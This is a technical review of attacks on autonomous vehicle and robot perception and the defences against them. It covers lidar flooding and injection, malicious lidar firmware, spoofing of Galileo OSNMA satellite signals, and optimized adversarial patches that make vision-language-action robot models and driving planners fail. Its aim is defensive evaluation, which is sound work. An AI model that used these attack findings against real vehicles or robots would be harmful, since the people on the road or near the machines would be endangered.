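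| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: flooding succeeded | Horizon: detected, no attack | AT128: adaptive attack succeeded | AT128: detected, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

Flooding hid the pedestrian from the Horizon almost completely until the car was 20 m away, roughly the distance it needs to brake from this speed. The adaptive attack was just as effective beyond 40 m but weaker at closer range. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the weaker result to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar signal it needs for timing.

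The close-range results for the AT128 are hard to interpret because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. Between 20 and 30 m, it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, so the attack may have had no effect at that range.

In a closed-loop test, a self-driving vehicle running Autoware hit an inflatable car at low speed while an attack flooded its lidar. In another run, it stopped for a false wall. The vehicle used the older VLP-32c lidar, so the test shows what a successful attack can do to a vehicle but does not measure how well fingerprinting works.

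### Coding the strength of the pulses as well

A receiver can also check how strong the two pulses are relative to each other. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a lidar chip designed to do this. For each measurement, the lidar picks a random interval Δ*t* and a random ratio *r* between the strengths of the two pulses, such as 5:3. It accepts a returning pair only if the measured values, Δ*t*′ and *r*′, are close enough to both:

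|Δ*t*′ − Δ*t*| ≤ τ and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ ε.

The ratio of the two pulses' intensities stays the same because both travel the same path and hit the same surface. A dark or distant car weakens them equally, so a 5:3 pair returns fainter but still at 5:3. The measured ratio changes if the light is strong enough to saturate the receiver.

Suppose that, in the example above, only one false pulse in ten has an acceptable strength relative to the first. The effective rate then drops from 125 to 12.5 pulses per microsecond, and the chance of a match falls from 92% to 22%. Tightening the tolerance to 1 ns had the same effect, but checking the strength doesn't require such precise timing.

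Nonaka and colleagues tested the idea indoors by flooding a prototype lidar aimed at a pedestrian 40 m away. The lidar lost every point without the code, but 73% of the points were correct with it. When there was no attack, the lidar lost no points with or without the code.

However, the team applied the strength check after the lidar had run, using recorded data from two scans of the scene at different laser strengths. They also compared the combined code only with no code, so it is unclear how much the strength check adds to an interval code. Although several of them had helped develop the adaptive attack, they tested the defense only against ordinary flooding.

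The prototype measured distances up to 120 m on surfaces that reflect 90% of the light, and up to 50 m on dark surfaces that reflect 10%. Nonaka and colleagues attribute the limit to an inefficient optical part in their setup, not to the code. The receiver circuits use 3.1 mW per channel, 60% less than the most comparable earlier chip. That figure doesn't include the laser. Useful light arrives less than 1% of the time, so the circuits save power by digitizing the signal only around each pulse.

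### Copies of genuine pulses

A secret code doesn't help if the attacker sends back the lidar's own pulses. A relay receives a pulse pair and returns it with the interval and strengths intact. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't cover relay attacks. A relay can only add delay, though, so it can't make an object appear closer to the car than the relay itself.

Mirrors cause a similar problem without any electronics by redirecting the lidar's own pulses. Objects can then appear in the wrong place or vanish, even though every pulse is genuine. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) suggests training a network to recognize mirror reflections by their brightness and pulse width, since mirrors don't scatter light as most surfaces do. This is only a proposal so far, and it would require large sets of lidar data labeled by material.

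### What longer codes cost

More pulses per measurement would make a code harder to match by chance, but eye-safety rules limit how much laser power a lidar may emit. According to Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, a lidar that sends *N* pulses per measurement must cut the power of each to 1/*N*, which reduces its range to roughly 1/√*N* of the single-pulse range. A lidar that reaches 200 m with one pulse would reach 141 m with two and 100 m with four.

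Four pulses have three intervals that an attacker must match. In the example above, 5 false pulses per microsecond would match all three only 0.09% of the time, but 125 would match them 77% of the time. Halving the range would therefore stop the weaker attack but not the adaptive one. The eye is less sensitive to 1,550 nm lasers, so they could send longer codes at higher power.

Coding the pulses' strength doesn't need extra pulses, but it also reduces range, because the receiver must be able to measure the weaker pulse. By the same square-root rule, a pulse at 60% of full power reaches about 77% as far.

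### Looking for impossible shadows

Software can also check the finished point cloud, which requires no new lidar. A real car blocks laser beams, so the lidar should measure few points inside or behind it. If the car is false and made of a few dozen points, most beams pass through it to whatever lies beyond.

CARLO, which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, developed, uses this principle to check every car that a detector reports. It first looks at all the points in the direction of the car's bounding box and calculates

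*g* = points behind the box / all points in that direction.

If 1,000 beams point toward a real car and 20 of them measure something behind it, *g* is 2%. If a fake car is made of 100 points and the other 900 beams pass through, *g* is 90%. When the result is unclear, CARLO runs a slower check of how much of the box is empty space. The two checks together take 8.5 ms per car on average.

CARLO reduced the average success rate of injection attacks to 5.5%, and an adaptive attack by its designers did not defeat it. CARLO didn't reduce the detectors' accuracy on real cars. In some cases accuracy rose slightly, because CARLO also removed ordinary errors, such as a flower bed detected as a car.

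But Sun, Cao and colleagues assumed that an attacker could inject at most 200 points. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues later injected more than 6,000 into the VLP-16, enough to replace the measurements from behind the false car and give it a convincing shadow. The same objection applies to Shadow-Catcher, a defense that looks for missing shadows. On newer lidars, random timing prevents such precise injection, so these checks may work better there, although Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues didn't test this.

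Neither check helps when an attacker removes a real car from the lidar data, because that leaves no bounding box to examine. Flooding leaves a conspicuous cloud of random points that software can detect, but detecting the attack doesn't reveal where a hidden pedestrian is.

### Recovering the echo from the raw signal

A lidar records how the brightness of the incoming light changes after each pulse, then normally keeps only the strongest peak. During flooding, that peak is usually false, but the weaker real echo often remains in the raw signal.

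*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses this recording to restore the point cloud. Many newer lidars fire several lasers at once in slightly different directions, and the paper's network, PULSAR-Net, uses this to tell false pulses from genuine echoes. The attacker's beam is wide enough to hit all the receivers, so the false pulses form the same pattern in every recording, while the genuine echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. The network marks and erases the false pulses, and the lidar then takes the strongest remaining peak.

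PULSAR-Net was trained entirely on simulated attacks, then tested on a real lidar that gave access to the raw signal. When the lidar was stationary, the network restored 92% of the vehicles that flooding had hidden. On a car moving at up to 30.5 km/h, it restored 73%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the chip's 73%, which is a share of points, not vehicles.

PULSAR-Net needs several lasers to fire at once. In a simulated test with only one laser firing at a time, it recovered 68% of the points, but an object detector still found almost no objects in the result. It also needs a powerful graphics card to process about 32 scans a second. Yoshida and colleagues did not check how often it creates false objects during driving. They suggest switching it on only after a separate detector has detected an attack, so it would have little effect on normal driving.

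The paper describes its simulated attack as stronger than any known one, because the pulses vary randomly in strength and timing. But the 2025 adaptive attack used a higher pulse rate, and the tests on the real lidar used only ordinary flooding.

### Coherent lidar

Coherent lidar measures distance in a different way that makes it naturally resistant to stray pulses. The common type, called frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) lidar, sends out a continuous beam whose frequency rises steadily. When the echo returns, the outgoing light has already moved on to a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the two and measures the difference, called the beat frequency:

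*f* = *s* × 2*d*/*c*,

where *s* is how fast the frequency rises. If it rises by 1 GHz in 10 microseconds, an echo from 30 m away produces a beat of 20 MHz. Light from an unrelated laser produces no steady beat, so the receiver largely ignores it.

An attacker who copies the frequency sweep could still produce a false beat. Rezaei and Hussein (2022) studied this attack on lidars that steer their beams electronically, but could not test a commercial model because none was available. Rezaei and Hussein (2023) proposed varying the sweep rate with a secret code derived from tiny manufacturing differences in each chip. A copied beam with the wrong sweep rate would then produce a drifting beat instead of a steady one.

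Coherent lidar could avoid much of the trade-off between longer codes and range, but Nonaka and colleagues consider it too complex and expensive for most cars currently. It also can't detect a mirror, because the reflected light is the lidar's own.

### Malicious software inside the lidar

All these defenses depend on the lidar itself being uncompromised. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put malicious code into a lidar's firmware, where it could add or delete points after the receiver had processed the light. The code stayed inactive until a coded light signal switched it on. Checking the pulses can't prevent this, because the pulses are genuine and the code changes the results afterward.

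On a real autonomous vehicle, the malicious code caused an emergency stop, an aborted mission and a collision with an obstacle that the code had deleted from the point cloud. The vehicle also had cameras, which the attack did not affect, but combining the sensors did not prevent the collision. Hallyburton and Pajic installed the code in a closed test environment with the manufacturer's help, so they did not show that an outsider could install it in a commercial lidar.

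Manufacturers can sign firmware so that the lidar runs only approved code. But a signature doesn't help if someone inserts malicious code before the manufacturer signs the firmware, and it often doesn't cover calibration files, which also affect the output. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend runtime attestation, in which the lidar regularly proves to the vehicle's computer which code it is running. This could expose code that changed after approval, but not malicious code already in the approved version.

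## Authenticating satellite navigation: Galileo's OSNMA

Unlike a lidar, which can check an echo against a code it generated, a satellite-navigation receiver only receives signals, so it can't check them unless the satellite adds something an attacker can't produce. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has done this since July 2025 with a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). A receiver can use OSNMA to verify the data in the signal, but not the signal's arrival time.

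### Position from messages and arrival times

Each satellite broadcasts a navigation message that describes its orbit and the error of its clock. It also sends a known sequence of rapid pulses, the spreading code, which the receiver uses to measure when the signal arrived. Multiplying the travel time by the speed of light gives the distance. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, which changes every measured distance by the same amount, so engineers call the result a pseudorange. Leaving out delays in the atmosphere, the pseudorange ρᵢ to satellite *i* is

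ρᵢ = √((*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*z* − *z*ᵢ)²) + *cb*,

where (*x*, *y*, *z*) is the receiver's position, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) the satellite's, *b* the receiver's clock error and *c* the speed of light. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

The satellite's position comes from the message, but the pseudorange comes from the arrival time, which OSNMA doesn't protect. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a signal with a genuine message and altered timing still passes the check. A delay of 100 ns adds 30 m to a pseudorange, and even 3 ns adds 0.9 m, about the error that took a car off a local road in the FusionRipper study. If someone records the signals at one place and rebroadcasts them at another, they all arrive equally late. The delay then becomes part of *b*, and the receiver calculates the position of the recording antenna.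 If the delays differ between satellites, the calculated position can be somewhere else.

### A tag first, its key later

The usual ways of authenticating a message don't suit a satellite broadcast. If all receivers shared a secret key with the satellites, an attacker could extract the key from any receiver. Digital signatures avoid this because receivers need only a public key to check them, but signatures are long. OSNMA has room for 40 bits every two seconds, so a typical 512-bit signature would take almost 26 seconds to send.

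OSNMA instead uses short tags and keeps the key for each tag secret until after the tag has gone out. This method, known as TESLA, works as follows:

1. The operator generates a long chain of keys. It starts from a random key and repeatedly applies a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each key is the hash of the one made before it, and the last one made is the root key. The satellites release the keys in the opposite order, starting from the root, so the published keys don't reveal the next one.
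2. The operator signs the root key, and the receiver checks this signature with a public key that it has stored, downloaded or received from the satellites.
3. The satellite sends its navigation data, followed by a tag of 40 bits computed from the data, the time and a key that is still secret.
4. The satellite releases the key. The receiver hashes it repeatedly until it reaches the root or another key that it has already verified. The keys are 30 seconds apart, so a receiver that last verified one an hour ago needs 120 hashes.
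5. The receiver computes the tag itself and accepts the data if the two tags match.

An attacker who guesses a tag has one chance in about 1.1 trillion of being right.

The satellites send data in blocks of 30 seconds. Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, gives a key delay of 30 seconds for ordinary tags and 330 seconds for "slow" tags, which are meant for receivers with less accurate clocks. For one set of data, the timeline is:

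| Time | The satellite sends | The receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 s | navigation data | stores the data |
| 30–60 s | tags for the data | stores the tags |
| 60–90 s | key for the ordinary tags | checks the key and the ordinary tags |
| 360–390 s | key for the slow tags | checks the key and the slow tags |

The receiver therefore waits about a minute before it can authenticate new data. Its position stays current because the receiver combines the latest signal arrival times with the last authenticated orbits, which remain valid for much longer than a minute.

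The wait matters most when a vehicle starts up. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), 95% of receivers that already have the public key and a verified chain key should obtain a first position from authenticated data within 130 seconds. For receivers that have only the public key, the figure is 300 seconds. A receiver with neither key can download the public key or wait up to six hours for the satellites to send it.

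### The need for an independent clock

Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute valid tags for false data. The receiver must therefore be sure that a tag arrived before its key was released, and it can't take the time from the signal it is checking. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) require a clock known to be within 15 seconds of the correct time, or within 165 seconds for slow tags. A receiver that can't meet even the 165-second limit must not use OSNMA.

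If a parked car's clock drifts by up to 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, it could be too inaccurate for ordinary tags after nine days and for slow ones after about three months. The car can then fetch the time over a secure internet connection. Setting the clock from the satellites is risky even when OSNMA has authenticated their messages, because the calculated time also depends on signal arrival times, which OSNMA doesn't authenticate.

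### Trucks, timing receivers and patrol boats

OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a smart tachograph that supports OSNMA. A tachograph records how long a driver has driven and rested, and does not steer the vehicle. OSNMA makes the record harder to falsify.

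The Service Centre's other examples are receivers that supply accurate time to critical infrastructure, Romanian patrol vessels, and a chip for wearables and asset trackers. It mentions self-driving and drone navigation only as emerging possibilities. The European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) says receivers for cars are already on sale, and the European Commission's *Observer* (2025) predicts that drones and self-driving cars will benefit. None of these sources names a robot, drone or car that steers by OSNMA-checked positions.

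The service definition also limits OSNMA to "non-safety critical purposes" unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. The Galileo programme does not plan to certify receivers, so a carmaker would have to show that the whole positioning system is safe.

### Forged and rebroadcast signals

OSNMA is mainly meant to stop forged messages. ESA tested receivers at Jammertest, an annual event where Norwegian authorities broadcast interference outdoors, and reports that the receivers distinguished genuine messages from modified ones. ESA doesn't give the number of attacks or any error rates.

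*Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, because outsiders designed its attacks specifically against OSNMA. It reports weaknesses in how receivers check the time and in how they resume authentication after an interruption. The main target was a commercial Septentrio receiver that took its independent time from an internet server.

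| Situation | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver just switched on | rebroadcast delayed by 29.5 s | rebroadcast delayed by 30.5 s |
| Receiver just switched on, time server also falsified | recording delayed by 32 s | not given |
| Receiver already tracking satellites | rebroadcast delayed by up to 1.4 s | rebroadcast delayed by 1.5 s |

OSNMA has to tolerate interruptions because vehicles drive through tunnels. After a gap, the receiver resumes as soon as it gets complete messages with valid keys, and a rebroadcast can supply these.

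The team also made a receiver accept forged messages, which is more serious because the attacker can then choose any position. But this was a software receiver that did not compare the signal's time with an independent clock. The result shows why OSNMA needs that check, but it does not show that an attacker can forge messages when the check works. The software rejected forged data when the team did not compute new tags for it.

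Wang and colleagues suggest allowing a smaller difference between the signal's time and the receiver's clock. This can cause false alarms, for example when a congested network delays the time server's reply. But internet time is usually accurate to tens of milliseconds, so a one-second limit should cause few false alarms. That limit would have stopped every rebroadcast in the table that didn't involve a falsified time server.

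A receiver that has been tracking satellites can apply a much stricter time check. If it loses the signal for ten seconds and its clock drifts by 20 parts per million, its time is still accurate to within 0.2 ms. A delay of 1.4 seconds is 7,000 times as large. The receiver guidelines recommend comparing the satellite time with the internal clock in this way, but this check would still miss a nearby rebroadcast that adds less than 0.2 ms.

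Other recommended checks work regardless of the delay. A receiver with several antennas can detect when all the signals come from one direction, whereas real satellites are spread across the sky. It can also check for unusual signal strength or for traces of the genuine signals beneath the false ones. A vehicle can compare the satellite track with its motion sensor readings, though this check has the limits described for ISD-SLAM.

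### Guessing the unpredictable symbols

A more sophisticated attacker tries to copy the signal with almost no delay. Tags and newly released keys are unpredictable, so the attacker must read each symbol (the signal's basic unit of data, lasting 4 ms) from the real satellite while already transmitting a copy. Waiting longer to decide a symbol's value makes the reading more reliable but delays the copy, while deciding early leads to errors that a receiver can look for.

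Shahid, Egea-Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary conditions for snapshot-based spoofing detection using OSNMA unpredictable symbols*, calculated how many symbols this takes. If the attacker gets each symbol wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error in *Q* symbols is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*Q*.

At an error rate of 10%, 22 symbols give a 90% chance of at least one error. At 1%, reaching the same chance takes about 230 symbols, which can mean waiting tens or even hundreds of seconds. Receiver noise causes hardly any confusion, since it corrupts only about one symbol in ten million even when the signal is fairly weak.

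In their design, the receiver records a short piece of signal containing seven to nine unpredictable symbols and sends them to a server, which compares them with the genuine ones. This suits devices that switch on only occasionally, but it requires a data connection.

The attacker can also correct a wrong guess partway through a symbol. A receiver that averages over the whole 4 ms symbol may then read the right value and miss the attack, so it has to examine the beginning of each symbol separately. Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution*, point out that only the beginning is unpredictable, which limits how well OSNMA can protect arrival times.

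### Authenticating the arrival times

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service (SAS) makes the spreading code itself unpredictable by encrypting the code of a separate signal, E6-C, with a secret key. The operator selects fragments of this encrypted code up to 16 ms long, one in every 200 ms, and encrypts each again with an OSNMA key that is not yet public. Receivers download these re-encrypted fragments in advance and record the radio signal when each one is due. Once OSNMA releases the key, the receiver decrypts the fragment and searches the recording for it. A match shows that the satellite's code was present and when it arrived.

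Only two satellites regularly transmit SAS, and they are on opposite sides of their orbit, so at most one is visible at a time. Galan-Figueras and colleagues used them to calculate an authenticated time. They put the antenna at a precisely known position, so the clock error was the only unknown. Their receiver recorded only 50 ms of signal at a time, too little to decode a navigation message, so they took the orbit data from downloaded files.

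On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted SAS for two hours. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated their positions from the encrypted signals. *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026), from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, describes this as the first civilian position with both data and ranges authenticated. Validation is due in 2027, before SAS becomes operational.

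SAS may still be too slow to keep a car on the road. The result arrives at least 10 seconds after the fragment, because the key takes that long to transmit. If a fragment is sent just too late for one key, the receiver must wait another 30 seconds for the next, so a false signal could go unnoticed for up to 40 seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels 167 m in 10 seconds and 667 m in 40. FusionRipper's successful attacks took less than 30 seconds on average. SAS would be more useful for confirming that a vehicle's position was correct a short time ago, with lane checks and motion sensors covering the time since then.

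SAS also can't rule out a rebroadcast, because a copied fragment is still genuine. Galan-Figueras and colleagues exclude advanced attacks of this kind from their analysis and suggest detecting them by checking signal strength and looking for traces of the original signal.

Chimera (chips-message robust authentication), proposed in 2017, is a counterpart to OSNMA for GPS, the American system. *Spoofing Missed-Detection Bounds for PRF GNSS Ranging Authentication Under AWGN Models* (2025) cites it among earlier work on authenticating ranges. Chimera would replace a small share of the spreading code's individual pulses, called chips, with secret values that a receiver can check once it has the key. The receiver could then authenticate both the data and the arrival time of a single civilian signal. Galileo's operator separately plans to include tags for GPS messages in OSNMA, but these would not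 protect GPS arrival times. Like OSNMA, Chimera would involve a delay, and it would not by itself detect a fast rebroadcast.

### Fewer satellites and no protection from jamming

According to EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, OSNMA does not change ordinary navigation performance, because its tags and keys use previously empty parts of the message. Many receivers need only a software update to support it.

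Requiring authenticated data mainly reduces the number of satellites a receiver can use. Most receivers combine Galileo with GPS and other systems, but OSNMA currently authenticates only Galileo's messages, so the receiver must ignore the rest. The minimum commitments in the service definition are new tags for at least four visible Galileo satellites in 95% of all 30-second periods, averaged over a year, and tags for all visible Galileo satellites within ten minutes only 80% of the time. Actual performance may be better, but these figures don't account for interference or buildings that block the view.

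A receiver can calculate its position from four satellites, but it cannot check the result. With four equations and four unknowns, a false arrival time produces a wrong position without any contradiction. A fifth satellite adds an equation that can reveal an inconsistency, and a sixth can help identify the false signal. Authenticating GPS messages as well as Galileo's would therefore make false arrival times easier to notice, because receivers would have more authenticated satellites to compare.

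OSNMA can't protect against jamming, in which a strong radio signal drowns out the satellites. Even jamming too weak to stop navigation can prevent authentication. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports that Finnish researchers recorded signals in eastern Estonia during a real jamming episode. Nobody was sending false signals, and their receiver never lost the satellites completely, but authentication failed for some satellites and was available less often overall.

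Authentication fails more easily than positioning because it needs error-free data. Each 30-second block consists of 15 pages, and a receiver must discard any page that fails its checksum. If jamming corrupts one page in 20 at random, all 15 arrive intact only 46% of the time. Receivers can recover some of the loss by combining parts of a key received from several satellites.

A vehicle therefore can't tell from a missing authentication whether it is being spoofed, being jammed or just driving past tall buildings. If it keeps using unauthenticated positions, an attacker can jam first and spoof afterward. If it rejects them, a cheap jammer can take away its satellite positioning. Such interference is common in parts of Europe. Poland reported 2,732 cases of jamming and spoofing in January 2025, according to the European Commission.

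## Random and optimized patches: what domain randomization gives

Domain randomization trains a model on simulated scenes whose colors, lighting, clutter and camera position change at random from one image to the next. Developers can use it to try to make the model insensitive to printed patches, which authentication can't keep out of a camera image. The method needs no extra hardware and adds no delay while the robot is working. Models trained this way often tolerate ordinary disturbances better, but there is little evidence that they withstand an optimized patch.

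### From a simulated table to a real one

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to train robots in simulation and use them in the real world without further training. They reasoned that if the simulated images varied enough, the real world would be another variation. They trained networks to locate simple shapes, such as a cone or a cube, on a simulated table. Each training image showed up to ten other objects under random lights, and the camera position varied by a few centimeters between images. The surfaces had random solid colors, gradients or checker patterns, and nothing looked realistic.

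Domain randomization worked on 480 real webcam images. The average error over eight shapes was about 1.0 cm when the target stood alone, 1.2 cm with other objects on the table, and 1.6 cm when something also covered part of it.

Image augmentation is closely related to domain randomization. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) explains that domain randomization changes the simulated scene, whereas augmentation changes the finished image, for example by adding noise or shifting it sideways. Augmentation therefore also works on recordings from real robots, which supply much of the training data for VLAs.

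Tobin and colleagues were not trying to stop attackers. But if a model has learned to ignore clutter and strange textures, it seems reasonable to hope that it will also ignore a sticker. The trouble is that randomized training minimizes an average. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes the training goal as the expected loss over random scene properties *e*, such as texture and lighting:

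average over *e* of loss(*e*).

An attacker instead searches for the *e* that maximizes loss(*e*). A model that fails on one patch in 10,000 has a very low average loss, but an attacker can still make it fail by finding that patch.

### The same colors in a different order

*RECLAIM* tested its patch-removal defense with two controls that show how far apart the average and the worst case can be. The team ran OpenVLA without any defense and pasted a 50-by-50-pixel patch into the background of its camera image. One control patch had the same pixels as the optimized UADA patch in shuffled order, and the other was plain gray.

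| Patch in the image | Successful rollouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 of 80 | 68.75% |
| Optimized patch, pixels shuffled | 167 of 240 | 69.58% |
| Plain gray | 163 of 240 | 67.92% |
| Optimized patch | 0 of 240 | 0% |

The shuffled patch had the same area and colors as the optimized one, so the failures came from the arrangement of the pixels. With only 80 clean rollouts, the experiment could have missed a loss of about ten percentage points from the control patches, but the optimized patch caused a loss of nearly 70.

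Unoptimized patches aren't always this harmless. Liu and colleagues put one under the object the robot had to handle, and it did some damage, though much less than the optimized version. Randomized training can plausibly reduce that damage, because the patch is acting as clutter in an awkward place.

### Random textures on driving planners

Bouzidi and colleagues made a similar comparison with DERAIL, their attack on four driving planners. In recorded street scenes, they digitally placed a patch on a nearby vehicle. The patch covered half the vehicle's width and half its height. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision that was the planner's fault.

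| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.30% | 2.15% | 13.56% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.34% | 9.24% | 10.68% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.59% | 2.60% | 9.12% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.69% | 0.73% | 2.90% |

Random patches made almost no difference to the three GTRS planners. They may have affected DiffusionDrive slightly, since the share of scenes in which it came dangerously close to a collision also rose, from 4.89% to 7.07%. With the optimized patch, that share was 22.80%.

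The gap is smaller than in the robot tests, and for GTRS-DP it is barely visible. Each patch had to work across all the scenes of a drive, which makes the attack harder. But the team tested each patch on the same scenes used to optimize it, so it might be less effective on new scenes.

### Why the arrangement matters: a linear example

A simple model shows how the same amount of change can have such different effects. A color patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values. Suppose the gripper's sideways movement is a weighted sum of these values, with weights that all have size *w*, half of them positive and half negative. The patch can raise or lower each value by ε, and each of these changes shifts the gripper by *w*ε in one direction or the other.

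An attacker who knows the weights chooses every sign so that all the pushes go the same way:

worst-case shift = 7,500 × *w*ε.

With random signs, most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical size of the shift (its standard deviation) is

random shift = √7,500 × *w*ε ≈ 87 × *w*ε.

The worst-case shift is therefore about 87 times the typical random shift (7,500/87). If each value can move the gripper by 0.01 mm, a random patch typically moves it by about 0.9 mm and an optimized one by 75 mm.

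Shuffling the optimized patch puts its signs in random positions, which reduces its effect to roughly that of a random patch. A gray patch on an evenly colored background changes all the values in the same direction, so the positive and negative weights cancel.

Random training images are very unlikely to include a patch close to the worst case. In this model, fewer than one random patch in 10¹⁶ reaches a tenth of the worst-case shift, and a typical VLA training run has only about a million examples (30,000 steps of 32 examples each).

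Training on random patches adds an average squared error of 7,500 × *w*²ε², which the model can reduce by making its weights smaller. But smaller weights reduce the random and worst-case shifts by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at 87. Suppose the gripper misses its target when the shift exceeds 9 mm. Random patches then almost never cause a miss, so training on them corrects little, while the optimized patch still moves the gripper 75 mm. To withstand that patch, the weights would have to be more than eight times smaller, but the model also uses those weights to respond to the real scene.

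### Where the linear picture stops

The factor of 87 is an upper limit even for a linear model. With unequal weights *w*ᵢ, the ratio is

Σ|*w*ᵢ| / √(Σ*w*ᵢ²),

which is largest when all the weights have the same size. If only 100 of the 7,500 values mattered, the ratio would be 10. It also falls to 50 if the three color values of each pixel always push in the same direction, because there are then only 2,500 independent choices.

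Real networks are approximately linear only for very small changes. A patch replaces the pixels underneath it, so the slopes an attacker calculated for the original image may no longer apply. Bouzidi and colleagues tested GTRS-Aug with faint changes to the whole front-camera image, moving each pixel value by 2/255 per step, up to a limit of 8/255. In a linear model, this attack would reach the limit after four steps, and further steps would change nothing. But the collision rate was 31.65% after five steps and 60.76% after 50, so the best direction for changing the pixels must have changed along the way.

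Larger changes also brought diminishing returns. The collision rate rose from 30.38% with a limit of 2/255 to 50.63% with 8/255, then leveled off at 54.43% for both 16/255 and 32/255, perhaps partly because some scenes contain nothing to hit. An optimized patch does not cause 87 times as many failures as a random one. The linear model explains the large gap between the two, but it can't be used to predict how many rollouts will fail.

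### Robot models trained on random disturbances

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary and randomized training on π₀. Randomized training retrains the model with randomly chosen disturbances of its images and instructions. The paper's own method, also called RobustVLA, focuses on whichever disturbance currently raises the model's error most, and adds small worst-case changes to images and actions. The figures are success rates in LIBERO.

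| Disturbance | Ordinary π₀ | Randomized training | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
| Random noise in the image | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Rotated image | 73.3% | 85.9% | 94.4% |
| Changed colors | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 93.1% | 80.8% | 94.2% |
| Confusing instructions | 79.2% | 56.7% | 80.2% |
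| Average of all 17 disturbances | 62.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |

Randomized training helped a lot with some image errors, but it made the model worse at ignoring irrelevant objects and confusing instructions, so the overall average hardly changed. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model adapted mainly to a few easy disturbances. RobustVLA did much better with almost no loss in nominal performance, and it runs about as fast as π₀. But the tests used random or preset disturbances, not an optimized patch, so they don't show how well either version would perform against an attacker.

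*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the model first on disturbances that gradually become stronger, then on clean data to recover its precision. The table shows success rates in LIBERO before and after this training.

| Test | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 70.25% → 69.25% | 96.50% → 95.75% | 89.75% → 92.50% |
| Patch of random noise | 50.25% → 57.75% | 92.50% → 95.25% | 90.00% → 91.75% |
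| Random parts covered | 35.75% → 39.75% | 94.50% → 95.25% | 87.25% → 92.25% |
| Random parts erased | 37.50% → 41.75% | 94.50% → 96.75% | 86.75% → 93.00% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the extra training. OpenVLA-OFT handled covered images almost perfectly before the training, while OpenVLA still failed more than half the time after it. A noise patch lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate by 20 percentage points here but had no measurable effect in the *RECLAIM* controls. A likely reason is that *RECLAIM* kept its patches on the background, whereas a randomly placed patch can hide the object the robot has to pick up.

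The benefits also depended on which disturbances the training included. For kinds of image disturbance it left out, OpenVLA's average success rate rose only from 68.56% to 68.63%. Strength mattered even for a familiar disturbance. OpenVLA succeeded in 65% of rollouts with the level of random noise in the main tests, but in only 1% with the much stronger noise from Guo and colleagues' tests. If training on weak noise doesn't prepare a model for strong noise, there is little reason to expect it to protect the model from a patch designed to exploit its weaknesses.

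On a real arm, the training raised successes under three image disturbances from 29 to 42 out of 60 trials. Without a disturbance, successes fell from 18 to 16 out of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. Xie and colleagues did not use an optimized patch in their main tests or on the real arm.

### An augmented planner under attack

Of the models in these studies, GTRS-Aug comes closest to an augmented model tested against an optimized patch. Results from many drives don't support Bouzidi and colleagues' suggestion that augmentation partly hardened it, which they based on its overall driving score falling least in a test on a single drive. The optimized patch multiplied GTRS-Aug's collision rate by about 3.5, compared with 4.2 for GTRS-Dense and only 1.1 for GTRS-DP. When the attacker could change the camera's pixels directly, GTRS-Aug's collision rate rose from 9.51% to 45.04%.

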